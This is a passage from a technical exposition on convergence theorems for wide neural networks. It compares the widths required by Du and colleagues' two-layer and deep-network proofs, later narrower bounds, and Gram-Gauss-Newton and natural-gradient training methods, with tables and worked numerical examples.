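The theorem includes existence and uniqueness because informal proofs usually take them for granted. They are difficult to establish for ReLU because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so the standard existence theorem for differential equations does not apply. Du and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their equation is strictly a differential inclusion, a generalisation that allows a set of velocities at a jump.

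The version that Zhu first submitted for review left half of the circular step unproved. It assumed the bound on each unit's movement, which is supposed to follow from the decay of the error. The final version derives this bound with a first-exit argument, which formalises the reasoning about t₀.

### The widths it demands

Because the constants are explicit, the theorem gives actual numbers. For tanh, inputs of length 1 and labels ±1, keeping G close to its starting value requires

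m > 451,584 n⁴ / λ0⁴

The power of n is 4 instead of 6 because tanh is smooth. When no unit moves farther than a small distance, every entry of G changes by at most 14 times that distance, so the norm of the change in G is at most n times this bound. For ReLU, an individual entry can change by more than its expected amount, and the proof bounds only the sum over all n² entries. The tanh requirement therefore has one fewer factor of n in √m and two fewer in m.

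Zhu calculated the required widths for random inputs on the unit sphere, with a failure probability of 1%. Each range runs from the median λ0 to the smallest among ten random sets of inputs.

| Requirement | 16 inputs in 8 dimensions | 32 inputs in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| G starts close to its limit | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ units | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ units |
| G stays close to its start | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ units | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ units |

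A network must meet both requirements, so the larger one sets the minimum width for the guarantee. For 16 labels, that minimum is at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units, or more than 10¹⁴ per sample. Zhu says that such widths are far beyond any network in use and that the theorem has little direct practical use. Because the theorem gives only a sufficient width, much smaller networks may still train successfully.

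### A tighter bound for the starting matrix

Writing the proof in Lean also exposed slack in the estimate of how close G(0) is to its limit. For ReLU, Hoeffding's inequality handled this step one entry at a time. Zhu uses the matrix Bernstein inequality, which treats the matrix as a whole. G(0) is an average of m/2 independent matrices, one for each pair of twin units. The inequality bounds the probability that this average deviates from its expected value by t or more:

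P(‖G(0) − G∞‖ ≥ t) ≤ 4n exp(−t² / (2v + 2Bt/3))

B is an upper bound on how much a single pair can contribute to the deviation, and v is an upper bound on the total variance. A smaller v gives a smaller required width.

The looser choice of v multiplies B² by the number of pairs, as if every pair made its largest contribution in the same direction. The tighter choice adds up the expected squares of the contributions and takes the norm of the sum. It is much smaller because different units respond to different combinations of inputs, so their largest contributions point in different directions. For 16 inputs, the looser variance per pair is 4n² = 1,024, while Zhu estimated the tighter one at 16 to 26. For 32 inputs, the looser value is 4,096 and Zhu's estimate of the tighter one is 27 to 37.

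| Inputs | Allowed deviation t | Width from the looser bound | Width from the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.3 | 400,000 | 7,500–11,200 |
| 32 | 0.3 | 1.7 million | 14,200–18,300 |
| 16 | about λ0/2 | 33–61 million | 0.55–1.4 million |
| 32 | about λ0/2 | 85–210 million | 0.59–1.9 million |

The rows for λ0/2 matter more for convergence, because a deviation of 0.3 is several times λ0 in these examples and could leave G singular. The tighter inequality was already a standard result, and Lean has checked it, but the variances used to calculate these widths are numerical estimates.

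The convergence theorem still uses the looser bound. Replacing that bound would not noticeably reduce the total width required, because keeping G close to its initial value takes at least ten million times as many units as getting it close to its limit at initialisation.

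## From two layers to many: the deep-network theorems and the width they need

In a two-layer network, the training inputs reach the hidden weights unchanged, whereas each later layer of a deep network receives the output of the layer before it. A small change in the early weights therefore alters the gradients of all later layers. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends the two-layer theorem to deep networks, proving that gradient descent still brings the training error to zero at a linear rate when every layer is trained. The width its theorems require grows exponentially with the number of layers for plain networks, but only polynomially for networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

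### One part of G for each layer

The plain network has H hidden layers of m units each. If z⁽ʰ⁾ is the output of layer h, then

z⁽⁰⁾ = x

z⁽ʰ⁾ = √(c/m) σ(W⁽ʰ⁾ z⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) for h = 1, …, H

f(x) = a · z⁽ᴴ⁾

At initialisation, all weights are independent standard normal variables, and the constant c keeps the hidden vectors close to length 1. The inputs have length 1 and the labels are bounded. The activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows its smooth approximation softplus, log(1 + exp(z)).

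The gradient of the output is a long vector with one block for each layer's weights. Inner products of gradients therefore split into a sum over layers, and so does the Gram matrix:

G = G⁽¹⁾ + … + G⁽ᴴ⁾ + G⁽ᵒᵘᵗ⁾

Each part is itself a Gram matrix and has no negative eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue of G is therefore at least as large as that of any single part, and a proof needs to follow only one of them. Du and colleagues chose G⁽ᴴ⁾, the part from the last hidden layer. If zᵢ is the vector that enters this layer for sample i, and wᵣ holds the incoming weights of unit r, its entries are

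G⁽ᴴ⁾ᵢⱼ = (zᵢ · zⱼ) × (c/m) Σ aᵣ² σ′(wᵣ · zᵢ) σ′(wᵣ · zⱼ)

This is the two-layer formula with zᵢ in place of xᵢ. The formula for an earlier layer would contain the product of all the later weight matrices, which is much harder to control.

The proof must still account for the movement of the earlier weights, since these determine the vectors zᵢ. The theorem shows that G⁽ᴴ⁾ stays nearly constant and that G as a whole stays positive definite.

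### The limiting matrix

As the width grows, G⁽ᴴ⁾ at random initialisation approaches a fixed matrix K⁽ᴴ⁾, which one can compute layer by layer. The starting point is K⁽⁰⁾ᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ. For each layer below the last,

K⁽ʰ⁾ᵢⱼ = c E[σ(u)σ(v)]

where u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the previous matrix supplies their variances and covariance. This is the inner product of the two samples' hidden vectors in an infinitely wide layer. The last step uses the derivative of the activation function:

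K⁽ᴴ⁾ᵢⱼ = c K⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾ᵢⱼ E[σ′(u)σ′(v)]

In this section, λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of K⁽ᴴ⁾. It is positive if no two inputs are parallel and the activation function is analytic and not a polynomial. The proof is by induction on the layers. If no two vectors entering a layer are parallel, the next matrix is positive definite, so no two vectors leaving the layer are parallel either.

The recursion also shows how λ0 depends on depth. ReLU has closed formulas for these averages, with c = 2, so it serves as an illustration even though the theorem doesn't cover it. For two perpendicular inputs, the values are:

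| Hidden layers H | Inner product of the vectors entering the last hidden layer | λ0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

Each plain layer moves the two hidden vectors closer together, and this part of G comes closer to being singular.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

At finite width, the inner products in each layer are averages over m random units, so they differ from their limiting values by about 1/√m. Each layer also receives the error from the layer below. If one layer can multiply that error by a constant C, H layers can multiply it by C^H. Du and colleagues write this factor as 2^O(H), meaning 2 raised to some constant multiple of H.

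Weight movement during training has a similar effect. An m-by-m matrix of standard normal numbers can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2√m. With the ReLU value c = 2, one layer can therefore stretch a small change in its input by up to 2√2, or about 2.8. Over ten layers, this bound reaches about 33,000.

The residual network replaces every hidden layer after the first by

z⁽ʰ⁾ = z⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ + (b/(H√m)) σ(W⁽ʰ⁾ z⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾)

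where b is a small constant. A change in z⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ passes straight through the first term, and the second term, called the residual branch, adds at most C/H times its size. After H layers the change has grown by a factor of at most (1 + C/H)^H, which is always below e^C. The table compares a plain network in which every layer doubles the error with a residual network in which C = 1.

| Layers | Growth in the plain network | Growth in the residual network |
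|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.69 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.70 |

Because the random error shrinks only as 1/√m, where m is the width, offsetting a growth factor of C requires a network C² times as wide. For ten layers, the plain network must be about a million times as wide, and the residual network about seven times.

The factor 1/H is essential to this argument because without it the growth factor would be (1 + C)^H, which is exponential again. Du and colleagues note that practitioners achieve a similar effect by starting the residual branches with small weights. The scaling also limits what depth contributes, since all the branches together add only a bounded amount to the first layer's output.

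### The theorems

Both theorems have the same conclusion as the two-layer theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ0/2.

The width must exceed a constant times the largest of the terms in the relevant column.

| Purpose of the condition | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| G⁽ᴴ⁾ stays close to its start | 2^O(H) n⁴/λ0⁴ | n⁴/(λ0⁴H⁶) and n²/(λ0²H²) |
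| Hidden vectors start with lengths near 1 | 2^O(H) n/δ | n/δ |
| G⁽ᴴ⁾ starts close to its limit | 2^O(H) n² log(Hn/δ)/λ0² | n² log(Hn/δ)/λ0² |
| Largest step size η, up to a constant | λ0/(2^O(H) n²) | λ0H²/n² |

The proof uses the same induction as the two-layer theorem but measures movement differently. In the two-layer network, every unit's weights stay close to their initial values. Du and colleagues note that this may fail in deeper networks, so they bound the root-mean-square movement of the units in each layer.

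For the plain network, this average movement is at most of order C^H √n ‖r(0)‖/(λ0√m). It must stay below a small multiple of λ0/(C^H n) to keep G⁽ᴴ⁾ well conditioned. Since ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n, the bound meets this requirement once √m exceeds a constant times C^(2H) n²/λ0². Squaring this gives the n⁴/λ0⁴ term in the width. The powers of n and λ0 are the same as in Zhu's two-layer theorem, which also requires a smooth activation.

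A third theorem covers convolutional residual networks, where m is the number of channels. The required width is again polynomial in n, H and 1/λ0, times a polynomial in the number of patches the network divides an image into.

### Why deeper residual networks do not need less width

The residual bound has H⁶ in a denominator, as if a deeper network could be narrower. However, λ0 itself shrinks with depth. The last hidden layer acts through a branch scaled by 1/H, so its gradients carry a factor 1/H and the entries of G⁽ᴴ⁾ a factor 1/H². Du and colleagues prove that λ0 is at least κ/H², where κ depends on the data and the activation but not on the depth. Substituting this value gives

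n⁴/(λ0⁴H⁶) = n⁴H⁸/(κ⁴H⁶) = n⁴H²/κ⁴

Doubling the depth therefore quadruples the required width, which matches the n⁴H² that Du and colleagues quote for their theorem. The condition on the starting matrix becomes n²H⁴ log(Hn/δ)/κ², which exceeds that width only when H is roughly n or more, far deeper than any ordinary network.

The number of steps changes as well. The step size is of order κ/n², so each step removes a fraction of order κ²/(n²H²) of the squared error. Reaching an error of ε takes about n²H² log(1/ε) steps. When Du and colleagues compare their result with others, they quote n² log(1/ε), omitting the factor H².

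Residual connections have the advantage that κ does not depend on the depth. In the plain ReLU example, the hidden vectors of two inputs moved steadily closer together. With residual connections, however, the smallest eigenvalue of the 2-by-2 limiting matrix for any pair of inputs stays above a lower bound determined by the data, regardless of the number of layers.

The factor 1/H² in λ0, by contrast, comes from the choice of G⁽ᴴ⁾. The part of G from the output weights has entries zᵢ⁽ᴴ⁾ · zⱼ⁽ᴴ⁾ and no such factor, so G as a whole may be much better conditioned than λ0 suggests. Du and colleagues expect that using all the parts of G would improve the rate but make the proof much more complicated.

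With n = 1,000 samples, H = 10 layers and all constants set to 1, n⁴H² is 10¹⁴ units per layer. Du and colleagues call the widths "still very large" and note that in realistic networks the number of parameters, not the width, is a large multiple of n. They list closing this gap as an important open problem.

### Is exponential width necessary for plain networks?

Both theorems give upper bounds on the width needed, so comparing them does not prove that a plain network needs exponential width. Du and colleagues say so in a footnote. They include the exponential factor to show where it arises in their analysis, and add that ReLU with carefully chosen starting weights may avoid it.

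A short calculation supports them. Each layer can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2.8, but a random ReLU layer with c = 2 preserves the squared length of a small change on average, because each unit is on with probability one half. Multiplying the factors of 2.8 across layers assumes that the change always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved a convergence theorem for deep ReLU networks at about the same time, and the width it requires is polynomial in depth even for plain networks. Du and colleagues report that this width is of order n³⁰H³⁰ log²(1/ε) and that training takes n⁶H² log(1/ε) steps. The width bound avoids the exponential dependence on H but has a much higher power of n. As in Li and Liang's two-layer result, the required width also grows as the target error ε shrinks.

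Du and colleagues argue that their bound suits common plain networks better, because these networks are not very deep and their datasets are large. Their example is VGG, an image classifier with 16 layers, trained on ImageNet, which has about a million images. The term n³⁰H³⁰ in their bound is then about 10²¹⁶. The rival bound n⁴C^H is smaller for any growth factor C below 10¹², but it is still at least 10²⁴, so neither bound helps in choosing the width of a real network.

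Zou and colleagues also analysed deep ReLU networks in 2018, with an emphasis on other loss functions, such as the hinge loss used in classification. Both ReLU analyses cover stochastic gradient descent, which Du and colleagues leave for future work, but apply to networks in which only some of the layers are trained. The papers also use different measures of how well separated the inputs are. For these reasons, Du and colleagues consider a fair comparison with the work of Allen-Zhu and colleagues impossible.

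### Narrower networks

Later proofs reduced the required width to a lower power of n. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) compare the widths that many proofs require, ignoring constants, logarithms, depth and the separation of the data. They list n²⁴ for Allen-Zhu and colleagues, which may come from a later version of that paper, and n¹⁷ for a 2019 analysis by Zou and Gu.

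The reductions went furthest for networks with one hidden layer. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need a width of about n²/d, where d is the input dimension. Song and colleagues (2021) need n^(5/3)/d, or n^(3/2)/d if the output weights are bounded. Montanari and Zhong need only n/d, which is nearly the smallest width that gives the network as many parameters as samples. With 10,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, n²/d is 100,000 hidden units, n^(5/3)/d is about 4,600 and n/d is 10, compared with 10¹⁶ for n⁴.

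The last figure comes with strong conditions. The inputs must be uniformly random on a sphere, and the output scale must be at least of order n/√(md). At the smallest permitted width, this makes the output about √n times its usual size. Multiplying the output by a large factor makes training lazy, so the scaling achieves much of what large width achieves in the other theorems.

Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) showed that one wide layer can be enough for convergence in deep networks, with a first hidden layer of width of order n² and later layers that may taper. Nguyen (2021) proved convergence for deep ReLU networks with widths linear in n.

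Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), as summarised by Tsipory and colleagues, showed that the smallest eigenvalue of G at initialisation is bounded below once the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers exceeds n log⁸ n, under assumptions on the data and the other layers. This product is the number of weights between the two layers, and the number required has the best possible order in n, apart from the logarithmic factor. However, for 10,000 samples log⁸ n is about 50 million, so two equal layers would each need some 700,000 units, compared with 100 without that factor. The eigenvalue bound also applies only at the start of training.

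For classification, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that a width polynomial in log n can be enough for two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) traces this to the fact that doubling the hidden weights of such a network doubles its output. In a network with H hidden layers and no biases, doubling all the hidden weights multiplies the output by 2^H, so the argument does not carry over to deeper networks.

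### Convergence without a nearly constant matrix

Some recent theorems reduce the width or let the weights move further by not requiring the Gram matrix to stay nearly constant. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, prove that a width of order log n is enough for a network with one hidden layer to converge if the inputs are only weakly correlated, as random inputs in very high dimensions are. They use a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality to bound the decay of the loss along the path of gradient flow.

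The logarithm may come from the number of units needed for every input to have at least one unit on. A random unit is off for a given input with probability one half, so m units are all off for that input with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For 1,000 inputs, 17 units are enough with 99% probability. With so few units, G is far from its infinite-width limit. The network still has more parameters than samples, because n nearly perpendicular inputs need a dimension of about n.

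Tsipory and colleagues keep G well conditioned in deep networks with smooth activations by adding random noise to gradient flow. They also add a pull towards zero that matches the distribution of the starting weights. With both additions, the long-run probability of a weight setting is proportional to its starting probability times exp(−βL), where L is half the mean squared error and a larger β means less noise.

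An inequality based on the second law of thermodynamics implies that events with a sufficiently small probability at initialization remain improbable at every later time. One such event is the Gram matrix G being badly conditioned, since the initial probability of this falls exponentially as the width increases. The weights can therefore move far from their initial values while G remains positive definite with high probability.

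The protection weakens as β grows, so the width must be at least of order βn, up to logarithms. The noise also keeps the expected loss from reaching zero. In the usual parameterisation without the factor 1/√m, the loss levels off at about n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks. Reaching a fixed small loss therefore requires a width of order n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deeper networks. With the factor 1/√m, both require a width of order n³. For one hidden layer, switching the noise off after a set time lets gradient flow bring the loss to zero with high probability, under further conditions.

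With this method, stronger noise could not reduce the required width much below n². An earlier result on generalisation implies that if β grew more slowly than n, training and test error would agree for large n. No network can predict random labels, so in that case none could fit them either, and a convergence theorem for arbitrary labels would be impossible.

In Tsipory and colleagues' experiments with one hidden layer, the Jacobian turned substantially away from its starting direction under noise, and the loss levelled off at a value proportional to 1/β. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between hidden vectors stayed clearly above zero. This matrix is the output weights' contribution to G, so its smallest eigenvalue is a lower bound for that of G. They did not make the same measurement on a deep network.

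All of these theorems concern the training error. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deep ReLU networks can also reach the best possible rate of improvement on new data as n grows, with a width polynomial in depth, n and d. The result shows that these networks do at least as well as kernel methods, but not that they do better.

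### The widths side by side

The table omits constants and logarithms, and shows λ0 only in the first two rows. A dash marks a detail missing from the published comparison or summary. In four rows the last column gives only how far the parameters move, because staying near their initial values does not by itself make G nearly constant.

| Result | Activation | Hidden layers | Layers trained | Width | What the proof maintains |
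|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer theorem of 2018 | ReLU | 1 | Hidden | n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) | G nearly constant |
| Du and colleagues, plain | Smooth | H | All | 2^O(H) n⁴/λ0⁴ | G⁽ᴴ⁾ nearly constant, G positive definite |
| Du and colleagues, residual | Smooth | H | All | n⁴H² for H below about n | G⁽ᴴ⁾ nearly constant, G positive definite |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU | H | Some | n³⁰H³⁰ or n²⁴ | Parameters near their start |
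| Zou and Gu | — | H | — | n¹⁷ | Parameters near their start |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Smooth | 1 | Hidden | n²/d | G positive definite |
| Song and colleagues | Bounded | 1 | — | n^(5/3)/d | Parameters near their start |
| Montanari and Zhong | — | 1 | — | n/d, with a large output scale | G nearly constant |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | — | H | — | n² in one layer | Parameters near their start |
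| Dana and colleagues | ReLU | 1 | — | log n, for weakly correlated inputs | Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality along the path |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Smooth | 1 | All | n², with noise | G positive definite with high probability |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Smooth | H | All | n³, with noise | G positive definite with high probability |

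## Cai and colleagues: using a stable Gram matrix to train faster

Gradient descent is slow along the eigenvectors of G with small eigenvalues. If G is invertible, a training method can use G⁻¹ to make every component of the error shrink equally fast. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, used this idea to build an algorithm for regression with the square loss. They proved that it converges quadratically for a sufficiently wide two-layer network, meaning that the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the error before it.

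### The shortest step that removes the linearised error

Suppose a training step changes the parameters by Δ. To first order, the residual becomes r + JΔ, so a step that removes the whole error in the linearised model must satisfy JΔ = −r. This is a system of n equations in p unknowns. If J has full row rank and p is larger than n, it has infinitely many solutions, and the shortest is

Δ = −JᵀG⁻¹r

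This is a solution because JJᵀG⁻¹r = r. Any other solution has the form Δ + z with Jz = 0. Such a z is perpendicular to every combination of the rows of J, including Δ, so adding it makes the step longer.

The Gram-Gauss-Newton method repeats this step, computing J, G and r afresh each time:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − JᵀG⁻¹r

In the earlier example with output gradients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and errors (3, 1), the step is (−5/3, −4/3, 1/3). Gradient flow makes the same change in the linearised model, but takes infinite time to complete it. Cai and colleagues describe their method as directly solving the kernel regression problem for the current tangent kernel at every step, whereas gradient descent only approaches the solution. If the model is linear in its parameters, one step finishes training. In a real network, J changes during the step, which leaves some error for the next one.

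With infinitely small steps, the residual follows

dr/dt = −JJᵀG⁻¹r = −r

Every component of the error now decays at the same rate, whatever the eigenvalues of G and however they change. Gauss-Newton flow therefore needs G to stay invertible but not constant. In *Error whitening*, Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) use this property to explain why Gauss-Newton methods often train networks faster than Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian of the loss and does not cancel G in this way. In their experiments on regression, physics problems and dynamic programming, Gauss-Newton also beat the widely used optimiser Adam and the newer Muon. For cross-entropy, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels decays at a uniform rate too, provided the method also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

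### A small matrix in place of a large one

The classical Gauss-Newton method solves the same linearised problem with the formula

Δ = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr

The Gauss-Newton method comes from Newton's method by dropping the second term of the Hessian, which contains the curvature of the outputs. In an overparameterised network, the p-by-p matrix JᵀJ is very large and never invertible. The Gram form avoids both problems because G has only n rows. Cai and colleagues shrink G further by using a mini-batch, a small group of training samples, at each step. With a million parameters and a batch of 128, JᵀJ has 10¹² entries and G has 16,384.

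Computing G for a batch takes about b²p operations, and inverting it takes about b³. Cai and colleagues argue that this adds little computation to backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, but whether it does depends on the architecture. With a batch of 128, forming G takes about 64 multiplications per weight and sample. A convolutional layer applies each weight at hundreds or thousands of positions in an image, so backpropagation already takes far more operations than that. A fully connected layer applies each weight once per sample, so forming G directly would take more operations than backpropagation. Fully connected layers allow a shortcut, though, because the inner product of two gradients splits into a product of two much shorter inner products.

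The method must also store a separate gradient for every sample, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs only their average. In the example, J has 128 million entries. For classification with several classes, J has one row for each pair of sample and class, so with ten classes G is ten times as wide and has a hundred times as many entries.

### Damping

If G has a very small eigenvalue, G⁻¹ has a very large one, and the step can be far too long for the linear approximation. The practical algorithm therefore uses two adjustable numbers, α and γ (λ in the original paper):

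θ(k+1) = θ(k) − Jᵀ(γG + αI)⁻¹r

With γ = 1 and α = 0, this is the original method. With γ = 0 it is gradient descent with step size 1/α. In the linearised model, one step multiplies the error component with eigenvalue λ by

1 − λ/(γλ + α)

Cai and colleagues used γ = 1 and α = 0.3 in one of their experiments. With these values, one step shrinks a component with eigenvalue 3 to 9% of its size, but a component with eigenvalue 0.01 only to 97%. Damping therefore brings back some of the slowness of gradient descent, but only for components with eigenvalues well below α.

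With γ = 1, this is the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which dates from the 1940s. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* that its continuous-time version shrinks each component at the rate λ/(λ + α). If α equals the smallest eigenvalue of G, all the rates lie between 1/2 and 1.

Adeoye, Petersen and Bemporad (2024), in *Regularized Gauss-Newton for Optimizing Overparameterized Neural Networks*, add a smooth parameter penalty to the loss. Their method inverts a matrix with only one more row than G. The penalty changes which solution is best, so training may stop before the fit is perfect, whereas damping leaves the set of zero-error solutions unchanged.

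### Why the error squares at every step

Let J̄ be the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The change in the outputs over the step is exactly J̄Δ, with no approximation. Since r = −JΔ, the new residual is

r(k+1) = r(k) + J̄Δ = (J̄ − J)Δ

The change in J over the step multiplies the step itself, and both are proportional to the present error. If J is β-Lipschitz, its average change is at most β‖Δ‖/2. The matrix JᵀG⁻¹ has norm 1/s, where s is the smallest singular value of J, so the step is no longer than ‖r(k)‖/s. Together these give

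‖r(k+1)‖ ≤ (β/(2s²)) ‖r(k)‖²

If β‖r‖/(2s²) is 0.1 at some step, the bound on this quantity falls to 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001 over the next three steps, as long as s does not shrink. The number of accurate digits doubles at each step, whereas gradient descent, which converges linearly, gains a fixed number per step.

The theorem of Cai and colleagues applies this argument to the two-layer network of Du and colleagues, with a smooth activation in place of ReLU. The inputs and labels are bounded, and λ0 is positive. If the width m is at least a constant times the larger of

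n⁴/λ0⁴ and n²d log(16n/δ)/λ0²

where d is the input dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ the Gram matrix is invertible at every step and

‖r(k+1)‖ ≤ (C/√m) ‖r(k)‖²

for a constant C that does not depend on m. The factor 1/√m is the curvature bound for wide networks from earlier. In the limit of infinite width the network is linear in its parameters, and one step is enough.

As in the proof of Du and colleagues, induction over the steps shows that training stays in the region where G is well conditioned. The width condition ensures that the first step shrinks the error by a constant factor, and later steps shrink it faster. The total movement is therefore at most the sum of a geometric series, which is of order n/λ0 regardless of width. If the network is wide enough, the smallest eigenvalue of G stays above λ0/2 within that distance of the start.

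With 100 samples, λ0 = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, n⁴/λ0⁴ is 10¹². It is this large partly because the proof bounds the norms of Jᵀ and G⁻¹ separately and multiplies them, which gives a loose bound of order √n/λ0 on the norm of JᵀG⁻¹. The exact norm is 1/s, which is at most √(2/λ0) in the region. With this value, the same argument needs only n²/λ0² in the first term, or 10⁶ in the example, and the second term then determines the width.

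### A worked example

The two-parameter network f = uv, started at (u, v) = (2, 1) with target 3, has error r = −1 and Gram matrix G = 5. The output gradient is (1, 2), so the step is (0.2, 0.4) and the new error is 2.2 × 1.4 − 3 = 0.08. The bound with β = 1 and s² = 5 is 0.1. For this network, the new error equals r²uv/G², where r, u, v and G are the values before the step.

| Step | (u, v) | G | Error | Error under gradient descent with η = 0.1 |
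|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | (2.2, 1.4) | 6.8 | 0.08 | −0.48 |
| 2 | (2.184, 1.374) | 6.66 | 0.0004 | −0.19 |
| 3 | (2.184, 1.374) | 6.66 | 0.00000001 | −0.07 |

The convergence is quadratic even though G rises by a third over the run. G need not stay nearly constant throughout training, because each step uses the current G. It is enough that J changes little within each step and that G stays well away from zero.

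With the same target and a starting point of (0.1, 0.1), G is only 0.02. The first step goes to (15.05, 15.05) and changes the error from −2.99 to 223.5.

### Mini-batches and Gauss-Seidel iteration

A mini-batch step removes the linearised error on its own b samples but disturbs the predictions on all the others. In the example with errors (3, 1) and a G with diagonal entries 2 and off-diagonal entries 1, using batches of one sample, correcting sample 1 changes the errors to (0, −0.5), and correcting sample 2 then changes them to (0.25, 0). After another pass through the data they are (0.0625, 0). Each further pass divides the remaining error by four, so convergence is linear rather than quadratic.

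When G is constant, this procedure is the Gauss-Seidel method, which solves a system of linear equations by adjusting one block of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. Its speed depends on how strongly the blocks interact. If the two gradients have length 1 and an inner product of 0.99, each pass multiplies the error by 0.98, so halving it takes about 34 passes. Full-batch training would finish in a single step. With mini-batches, the speed therefore depends again on the conditioning of G, a dependence the method was meant to remove.

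The second theorem of Cai and colleagues covers batches that follow one another in a fixed cyclic order. After T epochs, meaning T passes through the data, it gives

‖r‖ ≤ μ√n (1 − cλ0²/n²)ᵀ

where the superscript is the number of epochs, c is a constant and μ depends on the matrix that describes one pass of Gauss-Seidel iteration. For simplicity they assume that this matrix is diagonalisable. The width must be at least of order μ²n¹⁸/λ0¹⁶, and must also satisfy the second condition of the full-batch theorem. For 100 samples and λ0 = 0.1, n¹⁸/λ0¹⁶ is 10⁵².

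The guaranteed rate for mini-batch Gram-Gauss-Newton is no better than that for gradient descent. Du and colleagues allow a step size of order λ0/n², so each full gradient step removes a fraction of order λ0²/n² of the squared error. One epoch of the mini-batch method processes the same number of samples and has a guarantee of the same order. The evidence that it is faster therefore comes from experiments. The theorem does show that large mini-batch steps can converge, whereas earlier proofs for SGD relied on small steps.

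### Predicting age from photographs and X-rays

Cai and colleagues tested the method on two regression tasks. In one, the network predicts a person's age from a photograph of the face, with 60,000 training images. In the other, it predicts the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the left hand, with 12,611 labelled images. They trained ResNet-32, a residual network with 32 layers, on images of 64 by 64 pixels in batches of 128.

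Batch normalisation, a common component of such networks, makes each output depend on the other samples in the batch. The output is then no longer a function of the parameters and a single input, so Gram-Gauss-Newton does not directly apply. Cai and colleagues therefore ran their method on ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, and ran SGD with momentum on the network both with and without it.

On the face data, the training loss under Gram-Gauss-Newton fell to nearly zero within 30 epochs. Both SGD runs were much slower in both epochs and elapsed time. The results were similar on the bone-age data, where the test loss was also lower than with SGD. Cai and colleagues varied γ and α on the bone-age task and found that training was fastest with γ close to 1, as the linearised model predicts. With γ = 1, the choice of α made little difference.

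These results show that the method can work at ordinary widths, but they compare it only with SGD. They also do not test whether a stable G explains the method's performance, because the paper reports losses and not kernel measurements. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the gap between theory and practice, writing that their theorems serve "more as a motivation than a justification" of the algorithm. They expected the algorithm to work in much narrower networks and in other deep architectures.

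### The natural-gradient version

Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, reached the same update independently at about the same time. They started from natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions and not by how far the parameters move. For the square loss, with the generalised inverse that overparameterised models require, this gives

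θ(k+1) = θ(k) − ηJᵀG⁻¹r

Their general theorem has two conditions. J must have full row rank at the start, and it must stay within (C/3)s of its starting value, for some C below 1/2, throughout a ball of radius 3‖r(0)‖/s. Here s is the smallest singular value of the starting Jacobian. If η is at most (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², then

‖r(k)‖² ≤ (1 − η)ᵏ ‖r(0)‖²

Neither λ0 nor n appears in this rate, and as the network gets wider, C can shrink towards zero and η can approach 1. The convergence is only linear because the theorem bounds the total change in J, rather than bounding the change in proportion to the length of a step. This weaker bound allows the theorem to cover ReLU networks, whose Jacobian is discontinuous. For the two-layer ReLU network, the required width is of order n⁴/(ν²λ0⁴δ³), where ν is the standard deviation of the starting weights.

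Zhang and colleagues compared a network with hidden layers of 100 units to one with hidden layers of 6,000, using images of the digits 4 and 9. In the wider network, a natural-gradient step moved the outputs almost straight towards their targets, as the linear approximation predicts. They also proved linear convergence for K-FAC, a method that takes less computation and approximates the large matrix layer by layer. Its guaranteed rate depends on the conditioning of the input data rather than that of G.

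They also proved a bound on test error that matches the one Arora and colleagues had proved for gradient descent, as expected, since both methods end close to the same solution when the network is nearly linear. Later work has tried to determine whether the faster method leads to higher test error in networks that are not nearly linear.

### Exact Gauss-Newton in larger networks

Most Gauss-Newton experiments on large networks use approximations, so it is hard to tell what the exact method would do. Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024), in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization*, avoided this by using reversible networks, where a layer's input can be recovered from its output. For these networks they derived an efficient formula for a matrix J⁺ that satisfies JJ⁺ = I, and used it in place of JᵀG⁻¹. They trained networks with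 12 million parameters on MNIST and with 147 million parameters on CIFAR-10.

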